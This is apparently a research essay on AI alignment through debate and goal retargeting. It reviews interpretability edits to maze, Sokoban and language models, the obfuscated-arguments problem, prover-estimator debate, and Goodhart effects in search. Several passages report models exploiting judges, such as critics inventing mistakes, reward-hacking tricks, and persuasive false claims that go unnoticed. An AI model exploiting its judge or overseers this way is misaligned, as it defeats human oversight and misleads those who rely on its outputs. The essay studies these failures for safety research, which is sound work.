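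This partly persuaded Shah. He called the design plausible and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, though he expected working out the details would reveal more problems. He still thought real systems would be more closely tuned to their training domains and that search would play a minor role in them.

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human's search, even with full power to read and edit the brain, but Wentworth thought it would basically work. He gave the example of a man whose job had required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and to ship books abroad by Christmas, and argued that something in the man's head must therefore accept new goals. Wentworth admitted that most people don't seem to use this ability much most of the time.

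Another commenter argued against retargeting using the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts for judging who is likely to win. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but the shortcuts would no longer help and the stored endgame results would be useless. The commenter expected good shortcuts to multiply a system's speed, so an edited system would fall far behind unedited rivals. On this view, even an AI with a concept of human values would have to learn how to estimate the long-run effects of its actions on them. A third participant expected less competition, and thought edited systems could pursue human values inefficiently but well enough.

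Wentworth's maze and the chess example differ in how much the goal changes. In the maze, the old and new goals are both places, so the same guide works for both. In the chess example, the two goals, winning and hoarding pawns, require different knowledge. A debate verdict probably falls between these cases. What the system has learned about geology and pipes would carry over. But if training rewarded it for people's approval, what it has learned about impressing people would carry over too, so it would go on proposing sites that look good. The verdict could only choose among the sites proposed, so it couldn't select the sound but unremarkable site B if the system never proposed it.

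One commenter suggested that developers could also use tools that read a search's target to check whether the target is right. If it is wrong, they would restart training with changes and check again. The heuristics would then develop alongside the goal. But the developers would again be influencing the goal through training, which retargeting was supposed to let them avoid.

### Edits to game-playing networks

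Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came close to literal retargeting. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner instead. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that track the cheese. They then chose a location in the maze and set the number for it in one of these channels, one of 32,768 activations at that stage, to a high value. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese.

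In small mazes, the network's average probability per step of following the path to the chosen square was 0.647 when one channel was edited and 0.695 when all 11 were. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. It was hard to steer the network to some squares, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. The edits therefore only partly worked, even though the goal was just a location on a grid.

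There is better evidence of a search in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that has no built-in planner. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) independently found similar representations.

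Bush and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to make it take a longer route than it normally would. They tested this on two types of level, with 200 levels of each. Editing the agent's own route succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts, depending on the layer, and editing a box's route succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random directions of similar size succeeded on average in 28% to 34% of attempts for the agent and 4% to 32% for the box. These are strong results about plans, but the goal stayed the same because the boxes still had to reach their targets.

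Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a network of the same design and could read its plan directly from individual channels, without probes. They tested how often they could make the agent take a different action of their choosing by editing those channels or by using probes. For box movements, editing the channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and using probes in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which yielded "a predictive, not causal representation". This is a version of the near-neighbour problem, and it arose even in a small network where researchers can label every example by watching what the agent does next.

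Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a proven case of an agent that learned to pursue a goal by internal search, which Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. They also found that its internal values differ slightly from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, but the channels that hold its plan don't represent route length. It tends to take short routes because its plan grows a few squares at a time, and the shorter route usually joins up first. This tendency comes from how the search runs, so replacing the representation of the targets would not remove it. It is harmless in Sokoban, but a system that plans reservoirs could have a harmful tendency built into its search, and looking for a goal would not reveal it.

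### Edits to language models

A debate verdict only makes sense for a system that handles language, and there is less evidence about goals in such systems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids written as text. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the goal's approximate position, and plans several moves long. Things that resembled goals also easily distracted the model. In a grid with a key but no door to open, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

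Other researchers have changed language models' conclusions by editing concepts inside them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in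 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

One of their examples comes closer to editing a decision. The model had to repeat or switch an earlier choice, depending on whether the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Swapping the lens directions for the two strategies reversed its choice in both situations.

The weaker results matter more for a verdict target. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap would carry over to many uses, so that replacing France with China would change the capital, the language and the continent together. Across four kinds of concept, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and 101 did when they doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The poor result for number words is a concern if the target is a score, although number words may be a bad guide to how the model represents quantities. The basic lens also finds only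 concepts that match a single vocabulary item, and no single item expresses "what the judge would conclude after optimal debate".

Another of their experiments raises a more serious difficulty. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The edit changed what the model reported and reasoned about, but not its more automatic processing. A system edited to pursue the debate verdict might likewise state the new goal and reason about it correctly when questioned, while the process that produces its plans stayed the same. Asking the system about its goal would then be a poor check on whether the edit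 had worked.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of goals in a language model. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) whose output encodes the next task. The task could be correctly described from this output in over 90% of cases by the indentation of the new line, three tokens (word fragments) before the code for the task begins. When they copied the output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same task in C++ 96% of the time. So the encoding specifies the task without specifying how to do it, as a pointer should.

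The mechanism is also redundant. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped those 122 heads from reading the task, the model still performed it about as well as before. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. Editing only the 122 could therefore leave other heads still carrying the old goal.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also asked how the model keeps to its task over many words of code, given that this kind of network can't hold a state for long. They propose that it keeps re-reading the task from the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works on whatever is missing. To support this, they changed what the heads read from the prompt partway through a task, and the model switched to a different task.

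These experiments moved a goal from one square to another, changed the route to a goal, or exchanged one familiar concept or coding task for another. In each case the network could already use what the researchers put in, and none of the experiments replaced the standard by which a network ranks its plans. A verdict target would need a new composite concept that scores any plan, refers to a debate that never happens, and controls the outermost search for as long as the search runs.

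If models do keep re-reading their goals from the prompt, researchers could write a composite goal much more simply, in English. The model would combine "judge", "rebuttal" and "would conclude" as it does when understanding any sentence, and researchers would only have to make sure that its search reads its goal from that sentence alone. This would solve the problem of combining the concepts, but the model could still use a similar concept in place of the intended one. If it read "the verdict after optimal debate" but worked with its prediction of an ordinary verdict, it would appear to follow the goal on every question that people can check.

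## Obfuscated arguments and the limits of a model's own estimate

Even if researchers find the right concept and attach the search to it, the model still has to estimate, with limited computing power, what a judge would conclude after optimal debate. This is a serious problem for some plans, because an argument can be wrong even when nobody, including the system that produced it, can find the mistake.

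### Debates between people

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into such arguments when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. *Debate update* (2020) reports that they had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it had meant. Under their new rule, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. But they found no rule that solved what they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

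An obfuscated argument has a conclusion that both debaters know is false. Only a few of its many steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater who faces a long but sound argument can say much the same, claiming that there must be a mistake somewhere but it is hard to find. The judge sees almost the same debate in both cases, because all the steps the judge checks in the sound argument are correct, and so are almost all of those in the obfuscated one.

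Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime and Bob claims that it isn't. Bob cites the result of a primality test, a quick procedure that shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works, which relies on a lemma. Alice picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. At least one of her claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he always could, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and there is no known way to do that in a reasonable time. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the error, but only because the theorem assumed unlimited computing power. Alice can also make the same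 complaint about Bob's proof, saying that either the lemma is false or it doesn't support the test, but that she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it has none, whereas nobody would expect to find the factors even if they exist. But Barnes and Christiano think other cases are less clear, and point out that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

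Their physics examples are harder to dismiss. The debaters argued about problems involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and set out their arguments as trees. Each node in a tree is a question with an answer, and the answers directly below it should together imply that answer. A dishonest tree fails if some answer doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if an answer is obviously worse than the honest alternative. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the failure without examining every node, because at the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained it. As far as they could tell, somebody could build such a tree for every physics question they had studied.

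The honest trees were also long. Two had around 30 nodes each, with less than half of the tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, with one giving a claim a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. They also considered having the judge check whether a tree reflects how the debater came to the belief, but this doesn't identify dishonest trees because an honest debater who relied on intuition also has to replace it with explicit steps that a judge can follow.

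They concluded that if the debaters are bounded, people can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Such arguments must be short, or robust enough to fail only if many of their steps are wrong. This covers much less than the PSPACE theorem does, and less than Barnes and Christiano had hoped for from their questioning rule, which with unlimited debaters extends the theorem to some problems whose solutions are exponentially long. With debaters limited to polynomial time, the trustworthy conclusions shrink to the class MA, which contains the problems with written proofs that a randomized polynomial-time check will probably judge correctly. If the judge can check that many steps, there is little need for debate, because both debaters could write out their full proofs and a model trained to imitate a human could look for mistakes.

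The limit also matters outside mathematics. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check. For example, an engineer who has inspected many dam sites might recognise bad rock at a glance. A full argument from basic principles could take thousands of steps, none of which resembled how she recognised the rock. If an opponent offered an equally long argument that the rock was sound, she would know from experience that it was wrong but might not be able to find the error.

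### Writing the whole argument out

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, is to make Alice write out her argument in full. Wherever a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob then reads the whole argument and either accepts it or names one step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Since a person could check any step on its own, Bob can find a flaw by going through the steps in order. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. When human judgements are predictable, the number the protocol needs doesn't grow with T.

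Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice excludes any studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose she predicts a 75% chance that a person would call a certain study flawed, and Bob objects to the prediction. Human raters then judge whether that study is flawed, and Alice wins if the proportion who say yes is close enough to 75%. Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so the theorem for uncertain judgements includes a measure of how much the final answer shifts when all the predictions are slightly off. The number of human judgements grows with the square of that measure.

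However, the full argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same protocol, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model might solve a problem in relatively few steps, while a solution that people could check might need about as many steps as there are items in the training data. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the checkable solution is longer only by a polynomial factor, but it can still be far too long to write out. For example, if the model needs a million steps, the checkable solution might need the square of that, which is a trillion.

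The debaters could instead write out the model's short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the short version has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 checkable ones, they write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the short version can contain steps that neither debater can verify, which brings obfuscated arguments back. To defend the claim that a large number is prime, Alice can divide the possible factors into many intervals and say that none of them contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which interval to dispute, and if he has to check them all, expanding only one step saves no work.

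The post describes an attempt to fix this. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, about the factors of the result. He knows the answer, so he can expose the copy if it falsely claims it can solve problems of this type. The method works only if Bob can make up similar problems together with their solutions, and sometimes he can't. For instance, it is hard to produce even one proof-of-work puzzle, the kind that secures some digital currencies, along with its solution.

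### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

A newer protocol no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make Alice the prover, who breaks a claim down into subclaims, and Bob the estimator, who says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Their revision of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The revised protocol works as follows:

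1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim down into subclaims that she says settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim from the one Bob gave, Alice gains in proportion to the difference, as long as she named the right direction. If she named the wrong direction, she loses the same amount.
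5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge decides a claim small enough to check directly, and the debaters score Bob's last probability against that decision.

The rewards grow each round. Alice also gets a small initial reward based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first probability.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. That is enough to reject the original claim, which needs all ten to be true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim where Bob's probability is wrong. She will most likely pick a true one, which Bob gave a 90% chance of being true, so he is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, he will be off by about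 0.01. Bob lost the older game if he couldn't find the flaw, but in this one Alice can't benefit from a flaw that she can't find either.

The theorem makes a guarantee about honest provers, called completeness, and one about dishonest provers, called soundness. Completeness applies if Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim in her argument, and if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. The number ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors, and is lower for more stable arguments. In a debate of d rounds, an honest Alice's expected payoff is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The result allows for a small fraction of questions on which these conditions fail.

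Soundness means that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. If Alice lies on a tenth of the questions, she gets at most about nine-tenths of the honest payoff, plus η. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, and the guarantee holds even when her arguments are unstable.

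More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if, wherever it splits a claim into subclaims that each have at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong. If a random quarter is always wrong, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is always overturned, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because the conclusion always fails if exactly one random step is always wrong, even though each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

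The correction to this definition replaces a mistaken limit on changes in conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given others) with a limit on changes in each subclaim's overall probability. An argument therefore counts as stable only if it also survives errors that tend to occur together.

The drawback is that Alice loses when her argument is correct but unstable. Suppose she gives an argument of 1,000 steps, all of them correct. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. His claim about the conclusion is completely false, yet each of his probabilities is off by only 0.001, so Alice gains very little by challenging any of them. If one step really were wrong and nobody knew which, Bob would reasonably give the same probabilities. The protocol can't reward Alice's argument in the honest case without also rewarding it in the dishonest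 one, so it rejects both. She can still win if she finds a stable argument for the same conclusion.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary written before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth. Someone then has to establish that the evidence is independent, which may be hard for a human judge. In the comments, Barnes praised the theory but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, since people can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, obfuscated arguments may be a smaller problem in practice than those experiments suggested. Irving said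 that later debate experiments lacked the statistical power to detect the problem, so the absence of reports from them isn't reassuring.

Soundness concerns Alice's average payoff over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge gets any particular question right. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, and with ten subclaims it contains a factor of about a billion. Irving added in the comments that Bob has to know what Alice knows. This is easier to arrange if the same model plays both roles.

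Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with the protocol. They asked two copies of a language model with about one billion parameters questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger language models judged the final subclaims. Truthful reasoning didn't emerge, and the debaters settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the model's small size doesn't fully explain this, because training by gradient descent may not reach the equilibrium the theory describes. Their experiment is a weak test of that claim, because the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training, and they trained it to match the larger models' answers instead of to win the game. But nobody has yet shown that the protocol works in practice, and Buhl and colleagues still listed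 a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge may need to read very little to decide a debate correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge must inspect. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. The paper estimates that a million-bit input would require reading about 20 bits.

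In this method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the location of one whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that location, then Alice's values for the operation's result and its two inputs. In a computation of about a million operations, the location takes 20 bits and the check takes three more. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, then apply the same method to the computation the judge would use to decide it.

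This saves the judge's time but doesn't help Bob find the error. In the RSA-2048 debate, the judge could settle the question with a single division if Bob named a factor, but Bob can't find one. The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, and the paper lists the effect of limiting their computing power as an open problem.

### The ideal verdict and the estimate

Whether obfuscated arguments affect the debate-verdict target depends first on how the target defines "optimal". If Bob can use the best possible strategy, with unlimited computing power, he can find the flaw in any obfuscated argument. Even if the rules made him choose one half of the argument at a time, he could narrow 1,000 steps to the faulty one in ten choices. The ideal verdict on a bad plan would therefore be low, if the judge recognised the flaw once Bob pointed to it. If the definition limits Bob to what he can compute in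 an hour, he may not find the flaw, and the ideal verdict itself may be wrong. As far as this problem is concerned, the definition should assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

Assuming unlimited debaters doesn't give the model any more computing power to estimate the verdict. If the model simulates the debate, its simulated Bob is a bounded debater and may miss the flaw. If it predicts the verdict from what the argument looks like, it has the same difficulty as the judges in Barnes and Christiano's debates, because sound and obfuscated arguments look alike. The assumption thus moves the problem from the ideal verdict to the estimated verdict, which the search uses.

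In its simulation, the model could use the idea behind prover-estimator debate and give a low verdict to any plan whose supporting argument is unstable. A forecast of the city's water needs might pass this test if it rests on many independent surveys. The safety case for a dam might not, since the dam fails if any one of several essential parts fails. The search would then reject some safe dams along with the dangerous ones, which would be tolerable if a good plan with a stable argument remained. However, the soundness guarantee wouldn't automatically transfer to the search. It holds on average over a given set of questions, but a search looks for the plan with the highest estimate, which may be one of the exceptions.

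A defender of the target could reply that the model doesn't need to find the flaw. By definition, both debaters know that an obfuscated argument's conclusion is false, so a model that plays both sides knows it too. It could reason that a flaw must exist, that an unlimited Bob would find it, and that the ideal verdict is therefore low.

This is a legitimate way to estimate the ideal verdict, and it may often give the right number. But the model gets that number by deciding that the plan is bad and assuming that the debate would end accordingly, so the arguments and the judge have no influence on the result. The search then follows the model's opinion rather than the verdict of a debate, and researchers who trusted that opinion could have attached the search to it directly. For decisions that debate can't verify, Barnes and Christiano see a similar choice between finding a restricted class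 of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws and having to trust what the model has learned from its training data.

The two targets differ. The ideal verdict on site C is high, so a model that rates the site lower because it correctly predicts that the rain won't come makes a better choice, but only by departing from the target. On a question of values, such as the burial ground, doing the same would replace the judge's opinion with the model's.

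Developers would also struggle to check the model's estimate. If they held a debate about a plan that the model had marked down, the debater arguing against the plan might be unable to show what was wrong with it, even if the model was right. Developers then couldn't tell from the debate whether the plan was bad or the model had marked down a good plan by mistake.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

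Now suppose that the estimate does depend on the arguments. The model supports each plan with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be correct, and has time to check 20 of them at random. If one step is wrong, the model has a 2% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. Robust arguments are much easier to test. If an argument fails only when at least 100 of its steps are wrong, 20 random checks of a failed argument will find at least one error about 88% of the time.

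Suppose the search considers 10,000 plans, and 100 of them are harmful, each supported by an argument with one hidden flaw. The model finds the flaw in about two of these, and the other 98 survive. If it judges every other plan correctly, a developer who tested it on randomly chosen plans would measure an accuracy of about 99%.

The search, however, chooses the plan with the highest score. If the harmful survivors had the same range of scores as the sound plans, the top plan would be harmful only about 1% of the time. But they may well score higher, because an argument with a false step can deny the costs of a site that an honest argument has to admit. If the best sound plan scores 0.90 and a single harmful survivor scores 0.95, the search will choose the harmful plan. Judges' errors can affect the choice in the same way.

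Checking many more steps would still leave a large chance that a harmful plan survives. If the model checked 990 of the 1,000 steps in every plan, it would need 9.9 million checks instead of 200,000. Each harmful plan would then have only a 1% chance of surviving, but with 100 of them, the chance that at least one survived would still be about 63%.

The model could also adjust its scores for uncertainty. Before any checks, 1% of the plans are harmful. Among those that pass 20 checks, 0.98% are harmful, so passing is almost no evidence that a plan is harmless. Lowering every surviving plan's score by the same small amount to reflect this risk wouldn't change the ranking. The model could instead reject every plan whose case depends on a long chain of steps that must all be correct, but in this example that would rule out all 10,000 plans, including the 9,900 good ones.

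## Errors of the judge and what a search does with them

If the model could estimate the ideal verdict on every plan perfectly, the search would choose whatever plan the judge would favour after optimal debate, even one favoured by mistake. In the table of three reservoir sites, it would choose site C, with its false assumption about rainfall. Judge exploitation means raising a judge's score through such errors rather than by being right. When it happens in training, it is a form of reward hacking.

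A judge's errors can affect the choice of plan in three ways. A debater can persuade the judge of something false. A search that compares many plans tends to pick one that the judge overrates, even if no debater has misled anyone. And if the target refers to what a living person will conclude, a plan can score well by changing that person.

### Persuasion inside the debate

The formula for the ideal verdict doesn't reward honesty, so the truth of a statement matters only through its effect on the judge. Suppose Alice's best honest case for a site scores 0.6 after Bob's best reply. She also has a misleading case, and Bob has a correct rebuttal, but the judge finds the rebuttal unconvincing and gives 0.8. The ideal verdict is then 0.8. If the judge had accepted the rebuttal and given 0.2, Alice would have chosen the honest case, and the ideal verdict would have been 0.6. Bob can use the judge's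 weaknesses in the same way to lower a good plan's score. The ideal verdict is therefore reliable only if honesty is the winning strategy with this particular judge. Irving and colleagues treated whether it is as a question for experiments.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) predicts that better debaters will lead to better verdicts if models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. Optimal debaters are as good as possible at both, so the outcome depends on whether each misleading argument has a reply that the judge would accept. A misleading argument without one has its full effect on the verdict, even if no debater today would have thought of it.

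This complicates the choice of debaters. Unlimited computing power helps with obfuscated arguments, because it lets Bob find the hidden flaw. But it also lets both debaters find every argument that would mislead the judge. People learned to assess arguments by listening to other people, and there is little reason to expect them to judge reliably when debaters can search perfectly for arguments that persuade them.

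AI systems are already more persuasive than skilled people in some settings. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI's messages about as short and slow as the debaters'.

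The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. There was a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

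Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy, in which a single system argues for its answer, more than debate. They also concerned political opinions. An opponent would presumably have exposed some of the false claims, so the results apply to debate mainly when an opponent leaves a false claim unanswered, because the judge probably won't notice it unaided. If Alice makes 37 claims and Bob has room to answer only 12, the other 25 go unanswered. Equal and fairly tight length limits should reduce this problem, though they also leave less room for complicated truths.

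### The best-looking plan out of a thousand

A search can exploit the judge even if every debater is honest. Suppose the verdict on each plan equals its true benefit plus an error, where benefit and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The verdicts then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If a search picks the plan with the highest verdict out of 1,000, that verdict is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6.

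Benefit and error contribute equally to the spread of the verdicts, so on average they also contribute equally to the highest verdict. The chosen plan has a true benefit of about 2.3, and error adds another 2.3 to its verdict. The judge is right on average over all 1,000 plans but overrates the one the search picks. With a judge who made no errors, the search would have found a plan with a benefit of about 3.2.

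If debate halves the standard deviation of the error, the verdicts have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, and the highest is about 3.6. Benefit now accounts for 80% of the variance, so about 2.9 of the 3.6 is benefit. The city gets a better plan, but its verdict is lower, so a developer who compared the two systems by their verdicts would prefer the worse one. In general, if the error's standard deviation is σ, the chosen plan's benefit is about 3.24/√(1 + σ²). The model's mistakes in estimating the verdict add to the error. If the judge's errors and the model's are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, the benefit falls to about 1.9.

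When the judge's errors are normally distributed, searching more plans still helps. The highest-scoring of a million plans has a verdict of about 6.9, of which 3.4 is benefit. The judge overrates this plan more than the highest-scoring of 1,000, but it is still the better plan. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) confirms that the effect is weak for normal errors, because the correlation between measure and goal falls only slowly as selection becomes stricter.

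The result is very different if the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a bell curve. In a simplified example, the judge's error still has the smaller standard deviation of 0.5, but one plan in 200 also has an argument that completely fools the judge and adds 6 to the verdict. Among 1,000 plans, about five will have such an argument, and one of them will almost always win. The winner's true benefit averages only about 1.0, compared with 2.9 before. A search through just ten plans would do better, with an average benefit of about 1.3, because it would usually include none of these misleading cases.

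*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises, provided that the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it and has sufficiently light tails. It also proves that with heavy-tailed error, some ways of behaving earn arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the model's behaviour before optimisation. *On Goodhart's law* also gives a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.995, that fraction is about 10%, and a search that picks one plan in 1,000 selects a far smaller fraction.

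Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the judge's accuracy depends on the kind of plan. Suppose the judge is exactly right about plans with a benefit above 1 or below −1, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the plans in between. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans will nearly always be one of these middling plans. It will have a verdict of about 6.5 and a true benefit of about 0.4, while the best plan available has a benefit of about 3.2. Something like this could easily happen with reservoirs, since a judge who knows the region's ordinary sites well may judge an unusual design poorly.

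Developers couldn't rule this out by checking the judge on a random sample of plans. Random sampling rarely reaches the highest scores, so *Catastrophic Goodhart* tests reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings, partly by searching for text that they score highly. Checking the chosen plans may not help much either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

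### Experiments with judges under pressure

The best evidence on whether debate protects a judge comes from experiments with known answers. Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, keeping the weaker judge fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The model reached a lower peak accuracy when it learned from the judge's votes instead of the true answers, and adding a critic recovered about 45% of that loss.

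Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge's votes matched the true answers. Without a critic, the match got steadily worse during training. The model learned tricks that had nothing to do with mathematics, one of which appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer. The critic matters most for a developer without true answers, who can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

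However, the critic exploited the judge too. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of its critiques, it soon won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Even under the limits, a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because attacking earned more reward.

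They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing mistakes, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. In a separate test, they trained a critic with the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This is discouraging for the claim that honesty wins, because the critic had an incentive to argue for the truth and still struggled to persuade the judge. But the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

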